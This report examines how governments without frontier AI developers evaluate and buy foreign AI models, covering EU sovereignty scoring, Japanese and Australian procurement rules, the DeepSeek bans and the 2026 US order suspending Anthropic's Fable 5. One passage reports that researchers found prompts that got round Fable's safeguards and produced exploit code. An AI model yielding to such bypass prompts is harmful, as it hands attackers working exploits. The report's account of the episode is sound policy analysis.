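# How governments without frontier AI labs evaluate and choose foreign AI models

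## Which governments are choosing, and what are they choosing between?

Governments use general-purpose AI models to draft and summarise documents, answer questions from the public, translate between official languages and write software. The most capable models come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Governments of other countries must rent or download these models, or settle for a weaker model from a domestic developer.

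### Models, weights and tests

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and writes a reply one fragment of a word (a token) at a time. The reply depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model is good at predicting the next token in a huge body of text. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without anyone's permission, but nobody can tell by reading them what the model has learned or how it will answer a question about a disputed border.

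Training can continue after this first stage. In continued pre-training, engineers train an existing model on large amounts of additional raw text, such as text in a national language. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of chosen examples to change what the model knows or how it behaves. Fine-tuning is one of the main ways to improve alignment, which is how far a model's behaviour follows the intentions and values it is supposed to follow, including when nobody is watching. It is less obvious whose intentions and values those are when the developer is in San Francisco or Beijing and the user is a ministry in Nairobi.

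Buyers can learn little from reading a model's weights, so they depend on evaluations, which test what the model does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which checks whether a claim about a model holds, as an audit or a certificate does. For example, a developer's assurance that its model is politically neutral in Korean is a claim, while putting a thousand political questions to the model in Korean and scoring the answers is an evaluation.

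### Governments without a frontier developer

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over those developers through its market, its regional influence or its rules. "Frontier" means among the most capable models in existence. Because that is hard to define precisely, they use the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which is more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. They applied it using the location of each developer's headquarters and published outside estimates of training compute, as of 30 July 2026. Because the threshold measures compute rather than capability, a very efficient developer could come close to the frontier and still fall below it.

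The sample has twenty members. Five are European: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland and the European Union, which makes rules of its own. Five are Asian: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and India. The others are Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa, Brazil, Chile and Peru in Latin America, and Canada and Australia. The sample leaves out some buyers, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Malaysia. The team chose partly for regional spread and partly by which languages it could read. The members are grouped together because each must govern models from companies it can neither license nor tax, though economies such as Kenya's and Germany's have little in common.

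France and Canada are boundary cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute falls below the line of 10²⁶ operations. Mistral has since released a much larger model, Large 4, which is probably still below the line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight for each token of training text. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 52 billion active weights per token, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 320 trillion tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists about two dozen models from many countries, and the largest training set among them is 36 trillion tokens.

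The United Kingdom qualifies as an ordinary middle power but is an unusual buyer, because its government-run AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself, with the developers' agreement. This gives British officials knowledge that most governments have to get from others, but it doesn't give them power over developers. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI in British law, none of which places a duty on model providers.

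None of these governments is likely to catch up with the United States and China soon. South Korea has one of the more serious national programmes, but its science ministry counted eight notable South Korean models for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats dependence on the two countries as unavoidable and recommends ways to live with it, including hedging, which means using AI from several countries at once.

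### Five routes to a model

Lu and colleagues wrote their guide for governments deciding whether to buy a model or build one. Several of them led work on Singapore's SEA-LION models or Switzerland's Apertus, so they have direct experience of building models but know less about buying them. The routes they describe differ mainly in who holds the model's weights, and most of the other differences follow from that.

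| Route | Who holds the weights | Where the data go | Who can change or withdraw the model | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer or a cloud company | To the provider's computers, often abroad | The provider | The model's answers, and whatever the developer publishes |
| Private instance | Usually the vendor | To a dedicated installation, sometimes inside a government-approved cloud | The vendor, within the contract; the version stays fixed meanwhile | Answers and logs from a version that does not shift |
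| Licensed base model, tuned locally | The government, under licence | Nowhere outside a secure government environment | The government, within the licence | The weights, as far as the licence allows; rarely the training data |
| Open-weight model, tuned locally | The government, and anyone else who downloads the original | Wherever the government runs it | The government; the developer cannot recall a copy | The weights, but usually not the training data |
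| Model trained from scratch | The government or its research institute | Wherever the government runs it | The government | Everything, including the training data |

Hosted access is the quickest way to start. An agency sends text to the provider through a programming interface (API), receives the answer and pays by the token, and needs almost no hardware of its own. But the provider can raise the price, alter the model or end the service, and the big commercial developers replace their versions within months to about a year anyway. The provider's government can also intervene. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users.

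A private instance removes some of this uncertainty. The agency pays for its own installation of a trained model, through a service such as Amazon's Bedrock or directly from a developer such as Cohere, and the version does not change. Lu and colleagues expect this to be cheaper than paying by the token under steady heavy use and more expensive under light use. However, storing data inside the country does not guarantee control over them. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a law can require domestic storage and still leave a foreign company managing the data.

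With a licensed base model, the government obtains a commercial developer's model and does the later training itself, using its own data and facilities. Lu and colleagues describe this option but name no government that has taken it. Tuning an open-weight model is far more common and costs far less than training one from scratch. They also warn that most models called "open source" are only open-weight. A buyer can examine every weight in such a model and still not know what text it was trained on.

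Licences also affect the choice. Singapore's team trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch partly because the best open model at the time, Meta's LLaMA-1, could not be used commercially. Once models with freer licences appeared, the team switched to continued pre-training of other developers' models.

Training a model from scratch gives a government the most control. Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, took about six million hours of processor time to train on a publicly funded supercomputer. Few states have such a machine, and those that do rarely make the chips inside it. Japan's Noetra project, which is building Japanese models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings says this exposes it to American jurisdiction.

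Governments can add two further arrangements to a purchased model. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in the agency's own database and passes them to the model with the question, so the agency does not have to train the model on private files. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public agency, uses this method to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. In a sovereign cloud partnership, the state arranges for a company's model to run on hardware inside its borders or region. France and Germany announced one with Mistral and the software company SAP in November 2025, with European data centres and a supervisory board of European nationals. Governments also combine approaches. A ministry may well rent a commercial model for routine drafting while another office keeps sensitive work on a model of its own.

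### The supply in December 2026

Closed American models led the field at the start of December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

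Other measures give somewhat different gaps. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the US frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites another Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi scored 55 at its October launch. That placed it behind Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of every other closed model he lists. All these comparisons exclude unreleased models.

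The average gap matters less to a buyer than the gap on the work it needs done. In the results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 89.0 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, compared with 90.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 84.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. A ministry that wants help with reports and correspondence would give up very little by choosing Kimi, the open-weight model. But on Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi 13.1. An agency that hopes to have a model complete a large project unattended would be much further behind with Kimi than "three months" suggests. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and has a competing product, but the contrast is too large for that to explain it.

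Europe's main offer is Mistral Large 4, whose weights came out on 29 October. Mistral stresses that it trained the model from scratch on European infrastructure and that customers can host and adapt it themselves. The licence allows free use by anyone who does not sell model hosting, and the model covers all the official languages of the EU. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, but made that comparison before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Cornelißen places it behind the best Chinese open models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Mistral reports a score of 41 per cent for Large 4, while Amazon reports 30.1. A different test set-up or an earlier version of the model might explain the gap, but a procurement officer could not tell from the two announcements alone.

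A model with open weights can still be expensive to run. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the model's weights on the download site Hugging Face in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model's size at roughly three trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the model would take up about 1.5 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an agency would need about 19 of them just to hold one copy. SEA-LION's developers cut their largest model from 70 billion weights to 27 billion after users in Southeast Asia told them that smaller models suited their budgets better.

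An agency without the hardware can instead rent Kimi from Moonshot for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, though no lower than the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Renting sends the agency's text to Moonshot's servers, so it carries the same risks as other hosted access, both to the agency's data and of the provider withdrawing service. "Using a Chinese model" can therefore mean running it on one's own hardware or renting it from its developer, and public debate does not always distinguish the two.

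### The limits of the public record

Nobody has a complete list of which government uses which model. Governments announce the models they build but say much less about the ones they buy. Lu and colleagues mention a 12-month agreement between the Australian government and OpenAI for the "provision of AI" services, a description from which an outsider can learn almost nothing. They assume that more such contracts exist than public documents show, which seems a safe assumption. Defence is even harder to study. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their mapping because governments often do not publish the relevant instruments, and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist.

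Downloads are even harder to trace, because an agency can copy an open-weight model from Hugging Face without signing a purchase contract, so the procurement register may have no record of it. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, cites Hugging Face data in which Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the past year, more than those of any other country. The figure does not distinguish government downloads from those by other users, such as students. The cases that outsiders can study tend to be civilian projects that a government wanted to announce.

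## What rules and criteria decide which models a government may use?

Governments disclose few of their AI purchases, but they publish many of the rules they buy under. Some rules exclude a named supplier. Others set a minimum standard that every bidder must meet, or award points that count alongside price. Officials wrote most of these rules for cloud computing or for software in general and only later applied them to AI models. They therefore cover in great detail where data is stored and who owns the supplier, but contain little about the model itself.

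### The European Commission's scoring scheme

In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years to EU institutions. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) set out how officials would score each bid for sovereignty (roughly, freedom from foreign control). It is one of the few public schemes precise enough for a worked numerical example, and the Commission has invited other buyers to copy it.

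Officials judge a bid on eight objectives, from ownership to environmental impact. On each objective they give it one of five Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels, or SEALs:

- SEAL-0: companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and control is still foreign.
- SEAL-2: EU law applies and courts can enforce it, but the service depends on foreign suppliers in ways that matter.
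- SEAL-3: foreign suppliers have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependency.

They also give the bid points on each objective. For each one, they multiply the share of available points the bid won by the objective's weight, then add the eight results to get a Sovereignty Score out of 100.

The buyer first sets a minimum level and rejects any bid that falls below it on even one objective. It uses the score only to compare the remaining bids. The score is part of each bid's mark for quality. Tenders differ in how much the score counts towards that mark and in how much weight they give quality relative to price.

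AI comes under the "data and AI" objective, which carries 10 per cent of the weight. The Commission lists four factors for this objective: whether the customer alone controls the encryption keys, whether the customer can see who used the data and the AI models, whether the customer knows that storage and processing stay in Europe, and how far the AI models are developed, trained, hosted and governed under EU control. If the four factors counted equally, the last would be worth 2.5 points out of 100.

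### Two invented bids

Suppose an EU agency wants a cloud service with a built-in chatbot and sets SEAL-2 as its minimum. One bidder is a European firm with its own data centres and mostly open-source software, but its chatbot sends every question to a closed model in the United States. The other is a joint venture that runs licensed American cloud technology inside the EU and hosts an open-weight model there. The scoring below uses the Commission's weights with invented points and levels.

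| Objective | Weight | European firm: share of points | European firm: SEAL | Joint venture: share of points | Joint venture: SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic (ownership, finance, jobs) | 15% | 90% | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 80% | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 20% | 1 | 70% | 2 |
| Operational | 15% | 80% | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 70% | 3 | 40% | 2 |
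| Technology | 15% | 80% | 3 | 50% | 2 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 90% | 3 | 80% | 3 |
| Environmental | 5% | 80% | 3 | 60% | 2 |
| **Result** | 100% | **74.5** | **lowest: 1** | **57.5** | **lowest: 2** |

The European firm scores 17 points more, but the agency has to reject its whole bid because the firm's chatbot sends data out of Europe, which puts it at SEAL-1 on data and AI.

The firm could fix this by downloading an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and running it in its own data centres. If that raised its share of the data and AI points from 20 to 70 per cent, its score would rise 5 points to 79.5. Both bids would then pass, with the firm 22 points ahead. But if sovereignty made up a fifth of the overall mark, that lead would be worth only 4.4 points, and a cheaper or technically better joint venture could still win.

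Suppose the agency raises its minimum to SEAL-3. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, published in June 2026, lists AI designed in the EU among the main SEAL-3 requirements for data and AI. Read literally, this means the firm would fail with Kimi or Amazon's Ergo, however securely it hosted them, but would meet this requirement with a Mistral model. A model's country of origin is therefore worth a couple of points in the ranking, but it can decide the contract if the buyer requires SEAL-3.

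A buyer can make this less strict, because officials assess levels only for the services they class as critical. The Commission suggests computing, storage, networks, security, identity management and critical platform services as the core of that list, so an agency could leave the chatbot off it.

### What happened in the real tender

The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) reports that the Commission set SEAL-2 as its minimum and chose four suppliers in April 2026. Three groups that develop their own technology reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership of Post Telecom, OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth group, led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2. It uses Google Cloud technology that only EU companies operate, and Mistral is one of its partners. Foreign technology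 can therefore meet the minimum, provided a European company runs it.

Scaleway's result also suggests that the rule about EU-designed AI had little effect on this purchase. Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway wins EU Commission's sovereign cloud DPS* describes the company's AI service as built on open-weight models, and Chinese and American companies are prominent developers of such models.

In its June guidance, the Commission suggested relaxing SEAL-4, which it concluded is out of reach for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. It also found that checking bidders' claims took a lot of work, since the assessment relies on their own declarations and supporting documents. The assessment does not involve testing a model. The guidance counts 43 questions, 19 of which officials put to the bidder again for every technical layer of the service. The European Commission's *Sovereign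 Cloud Framework explained* (2026), released with the guidance, counts 48 criteria.

Sovereignty criteria also have to withstand legal challenges. Germany could award the contract for its federal AI cloud only after two losing bidders, Google and the IT company Adesso, withdrew their appeals, according to cloudmagazin (2026). A buyer that wants to prefer local suppliers is legally safer using a published scale than a general statement of values.

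### Europe's proposed law

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would bind national governments too. The act was still in the legislative process on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service published *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the proposal's own four assurance levels for cloud services. Almost every provider selling to the public sector would have to meet level 1, which includes keeping infrastructure and customer data in the EU. Level 2 adds staff in the EU, a security certificate, and safeguards against foreign access to data and foreign sanctions. At level 3, the provider must be under EU ownership and control, unless the Commission has recognised its home country. One condition for recognition is that the country cannot force providers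 to degrade or cut off a service. The United States would find this condition hard to meet after its export-control order of June 2026. Level 4 has no such exception and also requires the provider to show that no foreign entity effectively controls the design or development of its software.

The act's effect on AI models would depend on how an agency obtains them. A model rented through an API would probably count as a cloud service, so an American developer selling directly could reach level 2 at best unless the Commission recognised the United States. A European cloud company hosting a downloaded Chinese model could qualify for level 3, because that level depends on who owns the provider. It would have difficulty qualifying for level 4 if regulators treated the weights as a software component, because a Chinese company controlled their design. An agency running the same weights on its own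 computers would not be buying a cloud service, so the levels would not seem to apply.

The rule for buying AI systems would be milder. Buyers would have to give some credit for "Union added value", such as European technology or hardware, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. The proposal describes this criterion as "ancillary and not decisive". In *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the law firm Eubelius doubts that any criterion can be guaranteed not to decide a contract, because a buyer cannot know beforehand how close the bids will be. If a European bid gets 14 of the 15 points and an American one gets 2, the 12-point difference overturns any smaller lead the American bid has on price and quality.

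The proposal would let an agency ignore its required level if no recognised provider can supply the service, if an earlier tender drew no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. It gives no figure for "disproportionate", but a separate EU proposal on industrial products presumes that a cost is disproportionate if it is more than 25 per cent higher.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strict or too weak. Some foreign companies call it discriminatory, and Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* observes that a provider's level would depend more on its corporate structure and home country than on its engineering. But Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the proposal to preserve the status quo because it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information-security problem. The higher levels would apply only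 to activities that affect public order. A ministry's everyday drafting assistant might need only level 1, which the big American cloud companies could probably meet.

### Safety in the contract

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI deal more directly with how a system behaves. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current text in 2025, building on clauses that the city of Amsterdam had developed. The clauses are voluntary and come in two versions: a full one for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives welfare benefits, and a light one for other systems.

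A supplier that signs the full version promises to run a risk-management process, control the quality of its training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. It also promises suitable accuracy, robustness and cyber security, and the buyer gains a right to audit. The clauses leave payment, liability and most intellectual property questions to the rest of the contract.

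These safety requirements suit a supplier that built the whole system better than one that added a search tool and a user interface to somebody else's model. The latter can document its own work, but it usually can't show a ministry the training data of a model from OpenAI or Moonshot, because it has never seen that data. A general drafting assistant would also normally fall outside the high-risk category, so a buyer following the template would apply the light version to the product its staff use most.

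Australia also has model contract clauses, but they deal with supplier ownership. According to the Department of Finance's *Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence (FOCI)*, agencies can use them to build ownership safeguards into a contract and to respond when the supply chain changes, for instance if a foreign company buys the supplier.

### Japan's separate call for domestic models

Japan's Digital Agency runs Gennai (officially GENAI), a shared platform that gives civil servants access to generative AI. It started in 2025 with models from OpenAI, according to Customer Cloud, a company later chosen for the programme. The agency then opened a separate route for Japanese models.

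Japan's Digital Agency took applications from December 2025 to January 2026 and chose seven of 15 candidate models after a document review and performance tests. aitoolsjp's *Japan's Digital Agency Selects 7 Domestic LLMs for Government AI Platform* lists the criteria as development in Japan, practical performance on administrative work, and security. The agency gave particular weight to Japanese language ability and fit with Japanese culture and values. The wider trial of the platform runs from May 2026 to March 2027 and involves about 180,000 staff across the central ministries.

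In July 2026 Japan's Digital Agency began a trial of domestic models on a domestic cloud platform. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* calls it essential to use Japanese models adapted to the country's vocabulary, expressions and cultural values. The agency also kept the foreign models. eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) reports that it planned to run three Japanese models on Sakura Cloud and compare their answers with those of the two American models. One part of the platform therefore accepts only Japanese models, and officials can see what they gain or lose by that restriction. By contrast, a foreign model in the Commission's scheme loses points or fails a level before anyone has compared its answers with a European model's.

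The trial also examines a model's history more closely than most tenders do. *Japan government AI trial puts vendor know-how safeguards in focus* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that procurement now covers a model's development history, the legality of its training data, and the protection of confidential information. A Japanese developer can answer questions about the history and training data of a model it trained itself, but would have more trouble doing so for a foreign open-weight model that it had trained further in Japanese.

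For ordinary purchases of generative AI, Japanese ministries follow a guideline called DS-920. Its first edition, from May 2025, had each ministry appoint a chief AI officer and included a form for judging whether a planned use is high-risk, along with checklists for procurement and contracts. A 64-page version took effect on 1 September 2026, according to *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI* (Hamamoto, 2026). In October the Digital Agency added "GENAI Standards", which its *Government AI GENAI* presents as a way to spread the GENAI platform's safety standards through society.

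Despite its interest in domestic models, Japan's government requires ISMAP, its security assessment scheme for cloud services, but not a data centre in Japan, as Hamamoto (2026) notes in *Can You Actually Run an LLM Inside Japan?*. A model "available in the Tokyo region" may still process some requests elsewhere. Hamamoto read the documentation from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found that the newer a model is, the less likely it is that a customer can keep its processing inside Japan. A strict rule on location would therefore have prevented ministries from using some of the best models.

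### Australia's questions about ownership

Australia's federal government first considers who owns the supplier. Since July 2024, a security direction has required agencies to look for signs of foreign ownership, control or influence when they buy technology. The Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Risk Assessment Guidance* sets out the method. *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement* (Pollock, 2025) reports that the guidance became mandatory a year later for purchases of technology that handles official or classified information.

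An official begins with a questionnaire that takes 60 to 90 minutes and relies on public information. If the supplier's ultimate owner is from a country in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), the ownership check stops there and only ordinary cyber security checks remain. This would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

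For any other owner, the official checks whether the home country's government could compel the company to hand over private data, and whether Australia has sanctioned that country or publicly blamed it for a cyber attack. The official also looks for evidence of economic coercion, state-backed theft of intellectual property, or sanctions against the company for corruption. If none of these applies, the official checks for state ownership, politically exposed people in senior posts, and special treatment such as unusual state funding.

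A yes to any of these leads to two questions about access. The first is whether the product connects to the internet or the organisation's systems, or gives outsiders access. The second is whether the supplier collects unusual amounts of data. A yes to either question triggers a full assessment.

Moonshot AI would move directly to the access questions, since the department names China's National Intelligence Law as an example of a law that can compel companies. Mistral is harder to classify because France is a democracy with strong courts, but an official might see the company's dealings with the French state as a special relationship.

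In the full assessment, the official rates the threat by combining intent with capability. The intent rating depends on the record of the supplier's home country and on restrictions that other governments have imposed. The capability rating depends on how much access and control the product gives the supplier. Suppose an agency rates the intent behind a Chinese model as "expected", the second-highest step. If the agency sends its documents to the developer's servers, it might rate capability as "significant", which gives a "very high" threat in the department's table. If it instead runs a downloaded copy of the same model on an isolated machine, capability might fall to "limited" and the threat to "moderate".

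The official then estimates the likelihood and consequences of espionage, foreign interference and sabotage. The department counts the arbitrary suspension of a service as sabotage, but the shortcut for Five Eyes owners means that officials never have to rate that risk for an American supplier. The questionnaire also does not cover what the product does when it works as intended, so a model could give unreliable medical advice or one-sided political answers and still pass every question.

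Agencies can share their risk assessments of suppliers through a central service that the Department of Home Affairs set up under an October 2025 direction. iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* describes the service as a response to complaints about duplicated work. The government can also review a supplier's ownership risks centrally under Home Affairs' *Technology Vendor Review Framework*.

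### What the DeepSeek bans cover

The Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap, capable model, offered as an app and as open weights. Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks. Their orders had different legal grounds, though news outlets reported them as bans.

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the two companies behind the DeepSeek app to stop processing Italian users' data, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. South Korea's privacy regulator also relied on data protection law. New downloads of the app stopped there in February and resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. Under existing rules against products that endanger national information security, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek. In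 July 2025, Czechia's cyber security agency issued a warning about DeepSeek, and the government barred it from public administration, because Chinese law can oblige the company to give the Chinese state access to data.

The Italian and South Korean grounds don't apply when a ministry runs a copy of the model on its own server, because DeepSeek then receives no data. The Czech concern about data is also much weaker in that case. Taiwan's ground is broader, because officials could consider the model itself a dangerous product wherever it runs.

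On 4 February 2025, Australia's federal government directed agencies to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices. Home Affairs secretary Stephanie Foster cited the company's extensive data collection and the exposure of that data to orders from a foreign government, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. State governments then issued their own versions of the direction, two of which explicitly address DeepSeek's model weights.

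The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* exempts open-source language models if the "entire codebase is available for inspection", the model runs locally on a government system, and the agency has taken suitable precautions. The South Australian Government uses the same definition in its ruling. In both states, an agency may run a DeepSeek model on its own server even though it may not open the DeepSeek app on a work phone.

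The codebase condition makes more sense for ordinary software than for a language model, whose behaviour comes from its weights and not from the code that runs it. If "codebase" means only the code that runs the model, almost all open-weight models would pass, but the agency would learn very little from the inspection. Most would fail if the term also includes the training code and data.

It is also unclear whether the rules allow DeepSeek models hosted by other companies. Both states restrict everything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", and the exemption requires a government system. An American cloud company could offer a DeepSeek model from its own data centre without sending any data to China, but this arrangement doesn't clearly meet the exemption.

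Agencies that need the app itself can ask for an exception, but the grounds are narrow. Victoria limits exceptions to law enforcement and regulatory work, and approved staff must use a separate device with no access to official information. South Australia allows time-limited exceptions for national security and regulatory functions.

The bans also name one company, although the reasons for them apply to many. Any Chinese developer that offers a hosted service may collect users' data and is subject to the same Chinese laws. But the position in Western Australia's direction "does not extend to the use of other AI products" (WA Government, 2025). In October 2025 the public part of the federal deny list had three entries: DeepSeek, TikTok and the Russian security company Kaspersky. Unless officials have since added Moonshot, federal agencies are not banned outright from renting its Kimi model,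 but the ownership assessment would probably prevent them from doing so.

### Buyers with less leverage

Rules like these work best for buyers whose business suppliers most need. Google agreed to put its cloud technology under the control of a joint venture with the French company Thales, and the arrangement gave Google access to a large European market. A supplier has much less reason to do that for Kenya or Peru. The Commission's scheme would also be expensive to copy in full, since its own staff found the checking laborious.

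Australia's questionnaire takes far less work to run, but it is quick largely because it treats American suppliers as trusted at the first question. A government outside the Five Eyes that removed this shortcut would have to ask whether the US government, as well as China's, could compel a company to hand over data. The answer could well be yes for both, and almost every serious supplier would then need the longer assessment.

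Governments can gain bargaining power by buying jointly. Under the proposed European act, the Commission could buy cloud services and AI systems on behalf of national authorities if at least two member states agreed. Smaller countries elsewhere could try something similar through a regional body, but they would first have to agree on which foreign governments they distrust.

A poorer government can also download an open-weight model and keep its data in the country without negotiation. It then has no supplier to audit or contract to enforce, so it is responsible for any checks on the model.

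## How far does the risk of losing access shape the choice?

A government that rents a foreign model can lose access if the developer's home government stops allowing the developer to provide it. For American models, this risk was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to a commercial AI model for the first time.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cyber security programme.

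Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got around some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive on 12 June to suspend all access to the model by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the national security concern.

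Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. White House officials thought the evidence was serious. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Nearly 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

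On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the switch-off. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic could not yet say when their access would return.

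The restored product was slightly different because Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Foreign customers had no say in this trade-off, although a ministry's software team would notice it.

The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly any government could have built a service around it, and customers could return to an older Claude model. The precedent matters more, because British users lost access without notice even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

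### What governments said and did

Many of the strongest reactions came from people outside government. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected statements from seven European politicians, of whom only Benjamin Haddad, France's minister delegate for Europe, was a serving minister. He said Europe could not settle for being an open market dependent on technologies "designed, funded, and controlled elsewhere".

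Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the order by saying that the central question for national security "is a question of our AI capability" (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier was more diplomatic. He said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode further illustrated why Europe needs more technological sovereignty (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

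Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they failed to diversify. Canada had published a national AI strategy the week before the U.S. order that promised to give Canadians "choices in the AI tools they use".

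On 16 June, four days after the order, France decided to give about a million state employees an assistant built with Mistral. The decision fits Haddad's argument, but the order probably strengthened a case that officials had already made, since a government can hardly plan a system for a million people in four days. France, a boundary case, could turn to a domestic developer. Peru or Kenya could download Mistral's open weights but would still rely on a foreign company for the next version.

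The European Commission's proposals on cloud services and AI also predate the order, by nine days. Nolan reports that under the proposals, only around 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and the other 90 per cent would be open to all suppliers. If that estimate is right, fear of a cut-off would decide a minority of European purchases and have little influence on the rest.

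### The EU's wait for Mythos

A government can also lack access because the developer has not yet granted it. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most of the early partners were American, though Britain's AI Security Institute could test it. No European institution could see the vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in systems used by European banks and governments. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for access after learning of these vulnerabilities, The Next Web reported.

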